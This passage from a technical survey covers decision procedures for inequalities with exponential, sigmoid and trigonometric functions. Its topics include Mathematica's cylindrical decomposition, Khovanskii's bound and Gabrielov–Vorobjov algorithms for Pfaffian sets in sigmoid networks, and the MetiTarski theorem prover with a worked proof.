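An ordinary numerical method first finds approximate solutions. Around each approximation z, the program draws a disc of radius r and uses interval arithmetic to enclose all the values of f′ on the disc. If the enclosure, itself a disc, is at least m away from 0, and m·r is larger than |f(z)|, then the disc around z contains exactly one solution. For z = −0.9 and r = 0.01, f(z) is about 0.028 and we can take m = 7. Since m·r = 0.07 is larger than 0.028, there is exactly one solution within 0.01 of −0.9. It must be real, because the non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs.

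To check that it has found all the solutions, the program follows f(x) as x travels once around the edge of the square. The number of times f(x) winds around 0 equals the number of solutions inside, counted with multiplicity. Here there are 3 solutions, the real one near −0.9039 and a conjugate pair near 0.165 ± 0.599i. If one of the checks fails, the program doubles the precision and starts again.

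A similar test with higher derivatives can show that a disc contains exactly k solutions, but it cannot distinguish a root of multiplicity k from k separate roots close together. For the function in the test inequality, it could show that there are three roots near 0, but the program would again need a zero test to prove that they coincide. This method needs the zero test only for multiple roots, so it can solve most equations without it.

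### A system with one transcendental variable

In *Cylindrical decomposition for systems transcendental in the first variable* (2011), Strzeboński combined root isolation with cylindrical decomposition. The first variable may occur in transcendental functions, and the others may occur only in polynomials. Another example from the documentation of Reduce shows how this works. It asks for which x there is a y with

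S·y² + x²·y ≥ 1 and x² + y² ≤ 1, where S = sinh(x² + 1).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh t, is (e^t − e^(−t))/2, so S is always positive here. Let P = S·y² + x²·y − 1 and Q = y² + x² − 1. The task is to find the values of x for which some y gives P ≥ 0 and Q ≤ 0.

Projection treats P and Q as polynomials in y and S as a coefficient. The leading coefficients, S and 1, are never zero. The discriminant of P is x⁴ + 4S, which is always positive, and the discriminant of Q is 4(1 − x²), which is zero at −1 and 1. The resultant is

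(S·(1 − x²) − 1)² − x⁴·(1 − x²).

The next step requires root isolation for exp-log functions because S contains exponentials, whereas for polynomial systems it would only require isolating the roots of polynomials in x. The resultant has four real roots, near ±0.483 and ±0.883. Together with ±1, they divide the x-axis into seven open intervals and six points.

Lifting then substitutes a sample value of x from each cell and finds the roots of P and Q in y. Negative values of x give the same results as positive ones, because x occurs only as x².

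| Range of x | Sample | Roots of P | Roots of Q | Values of y that satisfy both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.483 to 0.483 | 0 | ±0.92 | ±1 | −1 to −0.92, and 0.92 to 1 |
| 0.483 to 0.883 | 0.7 | −0.82, 0.58 | ±0.71 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| 0.883 to 1 | 0.95 | −0.71, 0.43 | ±0.31 | none |
| above 1 | 2 | −0.15, 0.09 | none | none |

At the boundary near x = 0.883, P and Q share the root y ≈ 0.469, the only y that satisfies both conditions. At x = 1, Q ≤ 0 only for y = 0, where P is −1. The solutions are therefore all x from about −0.883 to 0.883, inclusive. The exact answer gives the endpoints as roots of the resultant.

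At a boundary point such as the root near 0.883, the coefficients of P are transcendental. According to Strzeboński's slides, Mathematica uses validated numerical methods in the lifting phase. These methods cannot prove that P and Q share a root, but here that follows from the resultant, which is zero at that point by definition.

### Gains and losses compared with one exponential

The procedure by McCallum and Weispfenning allows just one transcendental function, applied to the outermost variable, whereas Strzeboński's decomposition accepts combinations and nested functions too. For example, Wolfram's documentation includes the system

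e^x·y³ + y·log x = 1 and xy + e^x/x ≥ 2,

which contains both e^x and log x. The result describes all the solutions and not only whether there are any.

With this extra range, the unconditional guarantee no longer holds. In the system with e^x and log x, a boundary point r may require a zero test for an expression in r, e^r and log r, and the Hermite–Lindemann theorem does not cover such expressions.

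The order of the variables is still a limitation. In a network with one input x, a weight in the output layer can remain unknown, as in

w·σ(5σ(x) − 5/2) > σ(x) + 1/10.

When x comes first and w second, the decomposition gives a lower limit on w for each x. It cannot find the weights that work for every x, because that requires w to come before x. A weight inside a sigmoid, as in σ(wx), is not allowed either, because the exponential would then contain two variables.

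### What Mathematica's documentation promises

Wolfram introduced Reduce in 1988 and, according to its reference page, last updated it in 2023. Its results always describe exactly the same set as the input. The documentation guarantees success "in principle" only for systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real or complex numbers. For transcendental systems, it gives examples that Reduce can solve but no general guarantee.

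These examples include systems that are exp-log in the first variable and polynomial in the others, and systems with bounded elementary functions of the first variable. A third group allows other analytic functions on a bounded range, such as Bessel functions and the gamma function. The examples also include systems with several transcendental variables, provided that the region is bounded and there are as many equations as variables. One such system combines Γ(x + y + 1) − sin(xy) = 1 with a second equation, for x and y between 0 and 3.

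In one documented case, Reduce finds some complex solutions of x = e^(1/x) with |x| < 5 but cannot prove that there are no others. There are in fact infinitely many others. Substituting w = 1/x gives w·e^w = 1, which has infinitely many complex solutions whose absolute values grow without bound, so the corresponding values of x accumulate at 0.

Exact arithmetic with transcendental constants can also be slow. Wolfram's documentation gives a system of three polynomial equations in three variables whose constants include e, π and e^π, and limits the exact computation to 60 seconds because it takes a long time. Setting the working precision to 100 digits produces a solution quickly, but Wolfram warns that this solution may be incorrect.

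The related function Resolve eliminates quantifiers but does not necessarily solve the remaining formula. Wolfram's page on CylindricalDecomposition, another related function, gives examples with polynomial and algebraic functions whose coefficients may be exact transcendental numbers, such as e^π and log 2.

### Trigonometric polynomials on the whole line

A mixed trigonometric-polynomial combines x, sin x and cos x by addition and multiplication with rational coefficients. Formulas in one variable built from these functions have complete decision procedures on the whole line that assume no conjecture, including the one that follows from Chen and Xia's reduction to a bounded interval. The functions are not tame on the whole line, because the argument of the sine is unbounded.

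The equation x·sin x = 1 has infinitely many solutions, but they follow a pattern. For positive x, it is equivalent to sin x = 1/x, and since 1/x tends to 0, the solutions approach the multiples of π. Each interval from 2kπ to 2(k + 1)π, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, contains exactly two. An algorithm can therefore examine a bounded interval directly and treat all later periods together.

No conjecture is needed because sin x and cos x are algebraic expressions in the single exponential e^(ix), so the coprimality argument for e^x carries over. Exp-log functions allow nesting but exclude unbounded oscillation, and mixed trigonometric-polynomials do the reverse.

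Adding just cos(x²) destroys the repeating pattern. In *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, Laczkovich considers sums and products of x, sin(xⁿ) and cos(xⁿ) for all positive integers n. He shows that if Schanuel's conjecture holds, it is decidable whether such an expression has a root in a given interval. On the whole line, even the conjecture seems too weak to guarantee decidability. For example, 2 + cos x + cos(x²) is never 0 but takes arbitrarily small positive values, and Laczkovich asks whether it can fall below 1/(x² + 1).

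That question is easy to answer, because at x = √(3π) the expression is about 0.0026, which is below the value of 1/(x² + 1), about 0.096. The question is much harder with 1/(x² + 1)³ as the bound. For large x, the expression could fall below this bound only if π were within about 0.09/n⁴ of a fraction m/n² with m and n odd. Known bounds on how closely fractions can approximate π are too weak to rule this out for every n.

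## Algorithms for semi-Pfaffian sets

Apart from some special systems that Mathematica can solve, the procedures described so far allow transcendental functions of only one variable, or of one polynomial in several variables. A network with two inputs and the hidden neurons σ(x₁ + x₂) and σ(x₁ − x₂) is outside this range. Andrei Gabrielov and Nicolai Vorobjov designed algorithms that accept sigmoid networks with any number of inputs and layers, and proved bounds on the number of steps. But the algorithms rely on an oracle, and for most networks nobody knows how to implement it without assuming a conjecture.

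### Pfaffian chains

The algorithms work with Pfaffian functions, which Askold Khovanskii introduced at the end of the 1970s. In *Complexity of Computations with Pfaffian and Noetherian Functions*, Gabrielov and Vorobjov define a Pfaffian chain as a list of analytic functions f₁, …, f_r in which every partial derivative of fⱼ is a polynomial in the variables and f₁, …, fⱼ. The length r is the order of the chain, and its degree α is an upper bound on the degrees of these polynomials. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial of degree at most β in the variables and the members of a chain.

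| Function | Chain | Order r | Degree α |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^x | e^x | 1 | 1 |
| e^(e^x) | e^x, e^(e^x) | 2 | 2 |
| ln x, for x > 0 | 1/x, ln x | 2 | 2 |
| arctan x | 1/(x² + 1), arctan x | 2 | 3 |
| σ(x) | σ(x) | 1 | 2 |

The last row follows from σ′ = σ(1 − σ). *Khovanskii's Bezout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions* (2026) lists the same order and degree for the hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled sigmoid. The cosine is Pfaffian on a bounded interval but not on the whole line, because it has infinitely many zeros there.

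In a network, each sigmoid neuron adds one function to the chain. For a neuron fⱼ in the first layer, whose argument is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights wⱼᵢ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is wⱼᵢ·fⱼ(1 − fⱼ), which has degree 2. A second-layer neuron has the form g = σ(v₁f₁ + … + v_kf_k + c), and by the chain rule its derivative with respect to xᵢ is

g(1 − g)·(v₁w₁ᵢ·f₁(1 − f₁) + … + v_kw_kᵢ·f_k(1 − f_k)).

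This is a polynomial of degree 4 in g and the first-layer neurons. Each further layer raises the degree by 2, so N neurons in L layers form a chain of order N and degree 2L. A linear output layer adds nothing to the chain, and the output is a Pfaffian function with β = 1. The general rule for compositions in Gabrielov and Vorobjov's *Complexity of Stratifications of Semi-Pfaffian Sets* gives the same numbers.

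The connection with layered computation dates back at least to 1994, when *Deviation theorems for pfaffian sigmoids* studied circuits in which the step to the next layer solves a differential equation v′ = p(v), where the coefficients of the polynomial p come from earlier layers. *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (2024) proved that any computation with finitely many arithmetic, conditional and Pfaffian steps has a finite Pfaffian chain. It also notes that one computation can have several chains of different complexity, which matters for the bounds below.

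### Khovanskii's bound

Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions of a polynomial system by the product of the degrees. Khovanskii proved a counterpart for n Pfaffian equations in n variables. If the functions share a chain of order r and degree α and have degrees β₁, …, βₙ, the number of nondegenerate solutions is at most

2^(r(r−1)/2) · β₁⋯βₙ · (min(n, r)·α + β₁ + … + βₙ − n + 1)^r.

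A solution is nondegenerate if the gradients of the n functions are linearly independent there. For one equation in one variable, this means the root is simple. When r = 0, the formula reduces to Bézout's product β₁⋯βₙ.

Khovanskii's proof removes the functions of the chain one at a time. The neuron with feedback, whose steady states are the roots of 6σ(x) − 3 − x, needs just one such step. If a new variable y replaces σ(x), the steady states are the points where the line 6y − 3 − x = 0 meets the curve y = σ(x). The curve has slope y(1 − y) at each of its points, and the proof assigns a slope by the same formula to every point (x, y) of the plane. Between two neighbouring crossings, the line leaves the curve on one side and returns from that side, so by a generalization of Rolle's theorem the line's slope equals the assigned slope at some point on the line between them. The line has slope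 1/6, so such points satisfy the polynomial equation y(1 − y) = 1/6. Together with the equation of the line, this has two solutions, at x = ±√3, so there are at most three crossings. The formula gives the same bound for n = r = 1, α = 2 and β = 1, and the neuron does have three steady states.

For a longer chain, the proof repeats this step for each function. Each removal adds an equation whose degree is roughly the sum of the earlier degrees, so the degrees roughly double each time. The product 1·2·4⋯2^(r−1) equals 2^(r(r−1)/2), the factor that makes the bound so large for long chains.

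For one input and one hidden layer of N neurons, the formula becomes 2^(N(N−1)/2)·3^N. An elementary argument gives a much smaller bound. Setting the output c₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_Nx + b_N) equal to a given value and multiplying by all the denominators 1 + e^(−wⱼx − bⱼ) gives an equation of the form "sum of exponentials = 0". The sum has at most 2^N different exponents, one for each subset of the neurons. Dividing by one exponential and differentiating removes one term and at most one root, as in a chain of pseudo-derivatives, so the sum has at most 2^N − 1 real roots unless it is identically zero.

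| Hidden neurons | Khovanskii's bound | Counting terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 216 | 7 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10^18 | 1,023 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because β = 1 also allows a term in x, as in the neuron with feedback. With that term, the elementary bound becomes 2^(N+1) − 1, which is 3 for one neuron, 15 for three and 2,047 for ten. The two methods then give the same bound for a single neuron, but the gap between their bounds grows quickly as neurons are added.

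Choosing a better chain can also lower Khovanskii's bound. The neurons σ(x), σ(2x) and σ(3x) form a chain of order 3, for which the bound is 216. All three are rational functions of e^x, so clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree 6 in e^x, which is itself a chain of order 1 and degree 1. The bound is then 42, and counting the seven possible exponents lowers it to 6.

Bounds of this kind are loose even for polynomials, so the sigmoid is not the cause. For polynomial systems in n variables with m different monomials, Gabrielov and Vorobjov derive the bound 2^(m(m−1)/2)·(n + 1)^m on the number of nondegenerate solutions with all coordinates positive. For one polynomial in one variable with three terms, the bound is 64, but Descartes' rule of signs allows at most 2 positive roots.

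Khovanskii's bound is useful where counting exponents no longer works. The two-layer function v(x) = σ(5σ(x) − 5/2) − σ(x) has a chain of order 2 and degree 4, so it has at most 2·5² = 50 simple roots; it actually has three roots. For a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons in one layer, the local maxima of the output are among the common zeros of its two partial derivatives, both of degree 2. The bound limits the number of nondegenerate common zeros to 8·4·7³ = 10,976. According to *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bezout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions* (2026), the theorem also underlies bounds on the number of connected pieces of a set and on the computation needed to divide it into smooth parts.

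Gabrielov later proved that the same expression bounds the multiplicity of an isolated solution. The function 4σ(x) − 2 − x from the test inequality has a root of multiplicity 3 at 0, which equals the bound.

### Dividing a set into smooth pieces

A semi-Pfaffian set consists of the points in a given domain that satisfy a Boolean combination of conditions of the form f = 0 or g > 0, where all the functions share one Pfaffian chain. The inputs that make a sigmoid network violate a polynomial condition form such a set.

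Gabrielov and Vorobjov's stratification algorithm divides such a set into smooth pieces, called strata. It lists the partial derivatives of the defining functions in a fixed order and groups the points by the first derivative that is not zero. If that derivative is ∂h/∂xᵢ, all the points in the group lie on the smooth surface where h = 0 and ∂h/∂xᵢ ≠ 0. The algorithm then differentiates the remaining functions along this surface and groups the points again, repeating until all the functions vanish identically on the surface or the dimension has dropped to zero. The multiplicity bound makes each list of derivatives finite, because if a function and all its derivatives up to the order given by the bound are zero at a point, the function is zero everywhere nearby.

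The set where f(x) = 4σ(x) − 2 − x equals 0 is a small example. Since the multiplicity bound is 3, the algorithm only has to write down four systems:

- f = 0 and f′ ≠ 0;
- f = f′ = 0 and f″ ≠ 0;
- f = f′ = f″ = 0 and f‴ ≠ 0;
- f = f′ = f″ = f‴ = 0.

Each derivative is a polynomial in y = σ(x). For instance, f′ = −(2y − 1)². So far the algorithm has used only polynomial arithmetic, but its output does not show which of the four systems have solutions. Polynomial algebra rules out the second and the fourth, because f′ = 0 forces y = 1/2, where f″ = 0 and f‴ = −1/2. The third has the solution x = 0. Polynomial algebra cannot settle the first, because the conditions 4y − 2 − x = 0 and y ≠ 1/2 have many solutions, such as x = 2 and y = 1. To rule it out, we have to know that none of these solutions lies on the sigmoid curve, which means that the curve meets its tangent at x = 0 only at that point.

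Given any system of Pfaffian equations and inequalities, the oracle correctly decides whether the system has a solution in the domain. Gabrielov and Vorobjov do not specify how it works.

For a set defined by s conditions in n variables, the algorithm takes at most 3^s·s^(n+1)·B steps without the oracle and s^(n+r)·B steps with it, where

B = (α + β + 1)^((r+1)^(O(n))).

Without an oracle, the algorithm has to consider every combination of signs (positive, negative or zero) for the s functions, which gives the factor 3^s. With the oracle, it adds the functions one at a time and drops a combination as soon as it becomes inconsistent. A version of Khovanskii's theorem shows that the number of consistent combinations grows only polynomially with s, although the constants are large. For one input and three hidden neurons, with β = 1, the theorem's bound is smaller than 3^s only when s is at least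 31.

B is doubly exponential in the number of inputs n, as is the bound for cylindrical decomposition with polynomials. The number of neurons r appears in B's exponent. With three neurons in one layer and the hidden constant set to 1, B is 256 for one input, about 4 billion for two and about 3 × 10^38 for three.

### Projections and cylindrical decomposition

Quantifiers correspond to projections. The formula "there is an x with P(w, x)" describes the projection of the set of pairs (w, x) onto the w-axis. Tarski's method rewrites the projection of a polynomial set as another set defined without quantifiers. For Pfaffian functions this can be impossible, as an example by William Osgood shows. Consider the points (x, y, z) for which

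there is a u between 0 and 1 with y = xu and z = x·e^u.

These points form a two-dimensional surface, but no nonzero analytic function F vanishes on all of it near the origin. Let F_k be the part of F's power series of total degree k. On the surface, this part equals x^k·F_k(1, u, e^u), so F can be zero for all small x only if every F_k(1, u, e^u) is zero. Since no nontrivial polynomial relation between u and e^u holds for all u, every F_k must be zero, and so must F.

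A projection of a semi-Pfaffian set is called a sub-Pfaffian set, and it need not be semi-Pfaffian. The theory therefore uses Gabrielov's complement theorem in place of quantifier elimination. A sub-Pfaffian set is called restricted if it lies in a bounded region and the functions that define it are also defined on the region's boundary. By the theorem, the complement of a restricted set in that region is also sub-Pfaffian. Since "for all" means "there is no exception", any formula over such a region can be rewritten to use only "there is". Sigmoid networks are defined for all inputs, so any bounded input region is suitable.

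Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Complexity of Cylindrical Decompositions of Sub-Pfaffian Sets*, made the theorem algorithmic by constructing a cylindrical decomposition. Their algorithm has a "down" phase, which looks for the places where the shape of the projection changes, and an "up" phase, which builds the cells. The survey illustrates it with the sphere x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 1/2, whose projection onto the (x₁, x₂)-plane is a disc:

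1. On the sphere, the algorithm finds the points where the projection onto the plane is singular. These are the points of the equator, and they project to the circle around the disc.
2. On the equator, it finds the points where the projection onto the x₁-axis is singular, namely (1/√2, 0) and (−1/√2, 0) in the plane. Nothing is left to project after that, and the down phase ends.
3. The two points divide the x₁-interval from −1 to 1 into three open intervals and two points.
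4. Over the middle interval, every vertical line meets the circle twice. This gives five cells: the region above the circle, the upper arc, the inside, the lower arc and the region below.

The square contains 13 cells: three over each of the two division points, one over each outer interval, and five over the middle interval. The disc is the union of five of these 13 cells.

The same steps work for Pfaffian functions, including some that the earlier procedures reject. Strzeboński's decomposition does not allow an unknown weight inside a sigmoid, as in σ(wx). As a function of w and x, however, σ(wx) forms a Pfaffian chain of order 1 and degree 3, because its partial derivatives are wσ(1 − σ) and xσ(1 − σ). For a weight w between −1 and 1, some x between 0 and 1 satisfies σ(wx) > 3/5 exactly when w > ln(3/2), about 0.405. The complement is the set of weights for which σ(wx) never exceeds 3/5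 on that interval. Decomposing the range of weights takes only three cells: the point ln(3/2) and the intervals on either side of it. The algorithm describes each cell by a formula rather than by numerical endpoints.

Suppose the original set has n free and m quantified variables, s conditions and a projection of dimension d. The number of cells is then at most

s^((d!)²·(m+2n)^d·(r+m+2n)^d) · (α + β)^(r^(O(d(m+dn)))).

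In the example with σ(wx), the conditions x > 0, x < 1 and σ(wx) > 3/5 give s = 3, so the first factor is 3^12, about 530,000. For three hidden neurons, two free variables and one quantified variable, with d = 2, the exponent of s is 6,400. Gabrielov and Vorobjov describe the overall growth as doubly exponential in n³.

Another limitation is that the decomposition is cylindrical only after a linear change of coordinates. This change mixes the variables, which makes it hard to eliminate quantifiers one after another, because that requires a fixed variable order.

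Unbounded regions also need a different method, since nobody has proved the complement theorem for them. In *Relative Closure and the Complexity of Pfaffian Elimination*, Gabrielov replaces sub-Pfaffian sets with "limit sets", built from families of semi-Pfaffian sets by a closure operation. Any formula with quantifiers over Pfaffian functions defines a limit set whose complexity has an upper bound.

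### Why the oracle matters

The algorithms reduce complicated questions, such as those with several alternating quantifiers, to questions about whether systems are consistent. They need the oracle to answer these questions, so they are not decision procedures without it. A verification query is already a question about the consistency of a system, which the oracle can settle in a single call. Applying stratification without the oracle only produces a longer list of similar systems whose consistency must still be decided.

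The complexity bounds also depend on the oracle. They are stated in arithmetic operations on real numbers, with each oracle call counted as one step regardless of its actual running time. When the weights are rational, the arithmetic itself is manageable because the coefficients grow in a controlled way.

Gabrielov and Vorobjov write in their paper on stratification that it is "even unclear" whether an algorithm can decide consistency for arbitrary Pfaffian systems. The sign oracle in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* is much weaker than a consistency oracle, because it deals with one number at a time instead of searching a whole region in several dimensions.

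Known algorithms can replace the oracle for two classes of functions. The first is the polynomials, for which the methods of Tarski arithmetic decide consistency. The second is expressions of the form P(e^h, x₁, …, xₙ), where P and h are polynomials with integer coefficients and h is a fixed polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ. For this second class, stratification becomes an ordinary algorithm that runs in time at most s^(cn)·d^(2^(cn)) for s conditions of degree below d and some constant c. A network belongs to this class if, for example, it has a single hidden neuron, or if its hidden neurons are σ(h), σ(2h) and σ(3h) for the same h. For other sigmoid networks with rational weights, Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure could serve as the oracle if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

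Gabrielov and Vorobjov say that the same replacement works for the cylindrical decomposition, but this step needs care because the formulas for the cells can refer to several points of the set at once, each with its own copy of the variables. In the example with σ(wx), the only exponential is e^(wx). To decide whether the boundary weight belongs to the set, we must check whether σ(w·1) = 3/5 and σ(wx) > 3/5 can hold together for some x between 0 and 1. This system contains both e^w and e^(wx), so it is no longer in the class with one fixed h. The two conditions cannot both hold here, because the sigmoid is increasing, but the procedure for a single exponential does not cover the question.

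Numerical methods could answer many of the questions put to the oracle in practice. A systematic search through rational points finds a solution of any consistent system of strict inequalities, and on a bounded region interval arithmetic can rule out systems that are inconsistent by some margin. As with the test inequality, the difficult systems are those that barely have a solution or barely lack one. Stratification produces such systems because it separates the points where several functions vanish together.

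### Newer bounds and the lack of software

Later research has focused on how many cells are needed and how complex they are. *Effective Cylindrical Cell Decompositions for Restricted Sub-Pfaffian Sets* (Binyamini and Vorobjov, 2020) describes a set by its format, which for a semi-Pfaffian set is the number of variables, and its degree, which is the sum of the degrees of the functions that define it. In the earlier decomposition, the number of variables needed to describe a cell could grow with the degree of the original set. Because the number of variables appears in an exponent in the bounds, the bound for a second round of decomposition was no longer polynomial in the original degree.

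Binyamini and Vorobjov solved this by changing the definitions of format and degree. Under their definitions, a description can select one connected component of a semi-Pfaffian set without increasing either measure, whereas an explicit formula for that component may be very long. A collection of sets of fixed format then decomposes into cells whose number and degrees are polynomial in the original degree, and whose format does not depend on that degree. The linear change of coordinates is also no longer necessary. The result extends to formulas with any arrangement of quantifiers.

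This improvement is limited for neural networks because the authors fix the Pfaffian chain in advance. For a given network, the number of cells grows polynomially with the number and degree of the conditions on its inputs and outputs. Adding neurons changes the chain, and therefore the constants in the polynomial.

Binyamini, Novikov and Zak turned this behaviour into a general definition in *Sharply o-minimal structures and sharp cellular decomposition* (2022). A family of sets is o-minimal if every subset of the real line its formulas define is a finite union of points and intervals. It is sharply o-minimal if, for each format, the number of pieces is at most a polynomial in the degree. Restricted sub-Pfaffian sets have this property. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) explains that a sharp bound on the cells may require measuring format and degree differently,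 as in Binyamini and Vorobjov's work.

Binyamini, Carmon and Novikov (2026), in *Complex cells in sharply o-minimal structures*, extend the approach to complex numbers, using cells built from discs and rings instead of intervals. For sub-Pfaffian sets, the number of pieces their method needs is polynomial in the degree, while earlier methods of this type could need exponentially many. They also announce a paper that will prove sharp o-minimality for the real numbers with the unrestricted exponential function, the setting of Tarski's question.

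That result would not answer the question, and neither did Alex Wilkie's proof in the 1990s that this structure is o-minimal. A bound on the number of cells limits how many cases an algorithm has to examine, but the algorithm still needs the oracle to find out which cells are empty.

Recent papers use these theorems mainly to prove other results. *Sharp o-minimality and lattice point counting* (2025) uses restricted sub-Pfaffian sets to obtain effective lattice point counts, and *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) uses the sharp cell decomposition "as a black box" in learning theory. There appears to be no public implementation of the stratification or decomposition algorithms, even for the class with one exponential, where stratification does not need an oracle.

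## MetiTarski: proving inequalities through rational bounds

Gabrielov and Vorobjov's algorithms apply to every sigmoid network, but for most networks nobody can run them without an oracle. MetiTarski, an automatic theorem prover from the University of Cambridge, is a working program that has proved hundreds of inequalities with exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, but it may search forever even when the inequality is true. It replaces each of these functions with an upper or lower bound that is a rational function, meaning a quotient of two polynomials. The result is a statement of Tarski arithmetic, which existing programs can decide.

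Paulson (2022) recalls in *MetiTarski* that the project began with a remark by Jeremy Avigad, who in 2004 formalised a proof of the prime number theorem in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs and checking every step). Avigad remarked on how much time he had spent on trivial inequalities about the logarithm. Lawrence Paulson and Behzad Akbarpour set out to automate such proofs. They first tried interval arithmetic by hand, found it too crude for their problems, and turned to decision procedures for polynomials.

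### Bounds as axioms

To prove e^x ≤ g(x), it is enough to find a function u with e^x ≤ u(x) and u(x) ≤ g(x). If u and g are rational functions, clearing denominators turns the second inequality into a polynomial one. MetiTarski reads its bounds from files of axioms, where each axiom states a bound and the range where it holds. It does not compute sharper bounds during a search, so a proof can use only the bounds in those files.

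Akbarpour and Paulson, in *MetiTarski*, the main paper on the program, published in 2010, derive bounds for the exponential from two sources. The first is the Taylor series. If we cut it off after an odd power, as in 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6, the result is a lower bound for e^x on the whole line. Upper bounds follow from e^x = 1/e^(−x), because dividing by a positive lower bound gives an upper bound. The cubic polynomial gives

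e^x ≤ 6/(6 − 6x + 3x² − x³),

which holds until the denominator reaches zero near x = 1.60. Every rational upper bound has to stop somewhere, because e^x eventually outgrows any rational function. The identity e^x = (e^(x/2))² extends the range: applying the same bound to x/2 and squaring it gives a bound that holds up to x = 3.19.

The second source is continued fractions, which are nested fractions of the form a + b/(c + d/(…)). Truncating one gives a rational function. For the exponential, these functions have the form N(x)/N(−x), and the first two are (2 + x)/(2 − x) and (x² + 6x + 12)/(x² − 6x + 12). Near zero, they are usually much more accurate than Taylor bounds of similar size.

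Paulson (2026), in *Real-Valued Special Functions*, proves in Isabelle all the bounds used in MetiTarski's three axiom files for the exponential. The ranges below come from those proofs. An axiom may state a narrower range to keep the search small.

| Function | Lower bound for e^x | Upper bound for e^x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 + x | all x | – |
| Taylor polynomials of degree 3 and 5 | all x | – |
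| Taylor polynomial of degree 5 at x/3, cubed | all x | – |
| 2304/(48 − 24x + 6x² − x³)² | – | x ≤ 3.19 |
| 21743271936/(384 − 96x + 12x² − x³)⁴ | – | x ≤ 6.36 |
| Continued fractions of degree 2, 4 and 6 | x ≥ 0 | x ≤ 0 |
| Continued fraction of degree 3 | x ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4.64 |
| Continued fraction of degree 5 | x ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 7.293 |
| Continued fraction of degree 7 | x ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 9.943 |

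A general theorem in the same work covers reciprocals of Taylor polynomials, such as the bound with the limit 1.60.

The proofs of the continued-fraction bounds use a derivative. For example, the degree-3 bound is N(x)/N(−x), where N(x) = x³ + 12x² + 60x + 120. The difference ln(N(x)/N(−x)) − x is 0 at x = 0, and its derivative is x⁶/(N(x)·N(−x)). Both factors in the denominator are positive for x between 0 and 4.64, so the difference is nonnegative there and the bound is at least e^x.

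For large arguments, the way the user writes a sigmoid matters. The form e^x/(1 + e^x) needs an upper bound for e^x, and the files contain none beyond x = 9.943. The form 1/(1 + e^(−x)) needs only bounds for the exponential of a negative number, which hold however large x is. These bounds can still be weak. For example, e^(−20) is about 2 × 10^(−9), but the continued fraction of degree 6 gives an upper bound of 0.017. The fourth-power Taylor bound gives about 4 × 10^(−7), so it is the better choice for a neuron far into its flat region.

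The logarithm is easier to bound because all of its continued-fraction bounds hold for every x > 0, starting with (x − 1)/x ≤ ln x ≤ x − 1. Akbarpour and Paulson kept Taylor polynomials for sine and cosine, and even the longest of these become inaccurate beyond about |x| = 5. MetiTarski represents π only by fixed lower and upper bounds, 3.1415926 and 3.1415927.

### One proof, step by step

MetiTarski is a modified version of Metis, Joe Hurd's resolution theorem prover. To prove a statement, it tries to derive a contradiction from the statement's negation. It works with clauses, which are lists of conditions, called literals, joined by "or". From "P or A" and "not P or B" it derives "A or B", and the search succeeds when it derives a clause with no literals.

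Paulson's 2014 lecture *Automated Theorem Proving For Special Functions* goes through the proof that |e^x − 1| ≤ e^|x| − 1 for all x. A slightly shortened version follows.

1. **Negation.** Suppose that c is a counterexample, so that e^|c| < 1 + |e^c − 1|.
2. **Absolute values.** An axiom replaces |t| with −t and adds the literal t ≥ 0 for the case where this is wrong. Two uses of it give the clause "c ≥ 0 or e^c ≥ 1 or e^(−c) < 2 − e^c".
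3. **Lower bounds.** The axiom 1 + x ≤ e^x, applied to −c, turns the third literal into e^c < 1 + c. Applied to c, it turns this into 1 + c < 1 + c, which is false. The clause is now "c ≥ 0 or e^c ≥ 1".
4. **An upper bound.** A person can see that these two literals are equivalent. MetiTarski has to replace e^c with an upper bound and uses 2304/D², where D = 48 − 24c + 6c² − c³. The axiom states this bound for c ≤ 0, so the new clause is "c ≥ 0 or c > 0 or 2304/D² ≥ 1".
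5. **Division.** Multiplying the last literal by D² is allowed only if D² is positive. The axiom for division therefore adds the other case as a literal, which gives "c ≥ 0 or c > 0 or D² ≤ 2304 or D² ≤ 0".
6. **Deleting impossible literals.** To test the literal D² ≤ 2304, the program assumes that the other literals are false, which includes c < 0. It then asks a decision procedure for Tarski arithmetic whether any c < 0 satisfies D² ≤ 2304. None does, because every term of D is positive for c < 0 and so D is greater than 48. The program deletes the literal, and similar calls delete D² ≤ 0 and c > 0. This leaves c ≥ 0.
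7. **The other case.** Going back to the first clause with e^c ≥ 1 and c ≥ 0, the program gets e^c < e^c, which is impossible. What remains is "c < 0 or e^c < 1". The bound 1 + x ≤ e^x turns e^c < 1 into c < 0, which contradicts c ≥ 0 and completes the proof.

MetiTarski selects bounds during resolution, by trying axioms that match the current literal, and has no separate algorithm for this. A proof may use different bounds on different parts of the range. If an unknown factor multiplies the function, as in u·e^c ≤ v, MetiTarski also has to split on the sign of u before it can isolate e^c.

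Most resolution steps lead nowhere, so the program needs a rule for choosing which literal to work on. Standard rules remove the most complicated expressions first. They would treat a long rational bound as more complicated than the exponential it replaces, so Akbarpour and Paulson changed the weights to make the special functions count as more complicated. With 10 seconds per problem, this version proved 76% of their problems, compared with 42% without any ordering. With a common refinement that selects only negated literals, the program proved 10%, although in theory the refinement loses no proofs.

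The decision procedure also removes clauses whose polynomial part already follows from known facts, because they would slow every later call without helping the proof. This made about 4% of the problems significantly faster to solve.

### The test inequality

Suppose that c ≥ 0 violates the test inequality, so (c − 2)e^c + c + 2 < 0. Isolating e^c requires a split on the sign of c − 2:

- If c > 2, then e^c < −(c + 2)/(c − 2). The right side is negative, which contradicts the axiom e^c ≥ 0.
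- If c = 2, the condition becomes 4 < 0.
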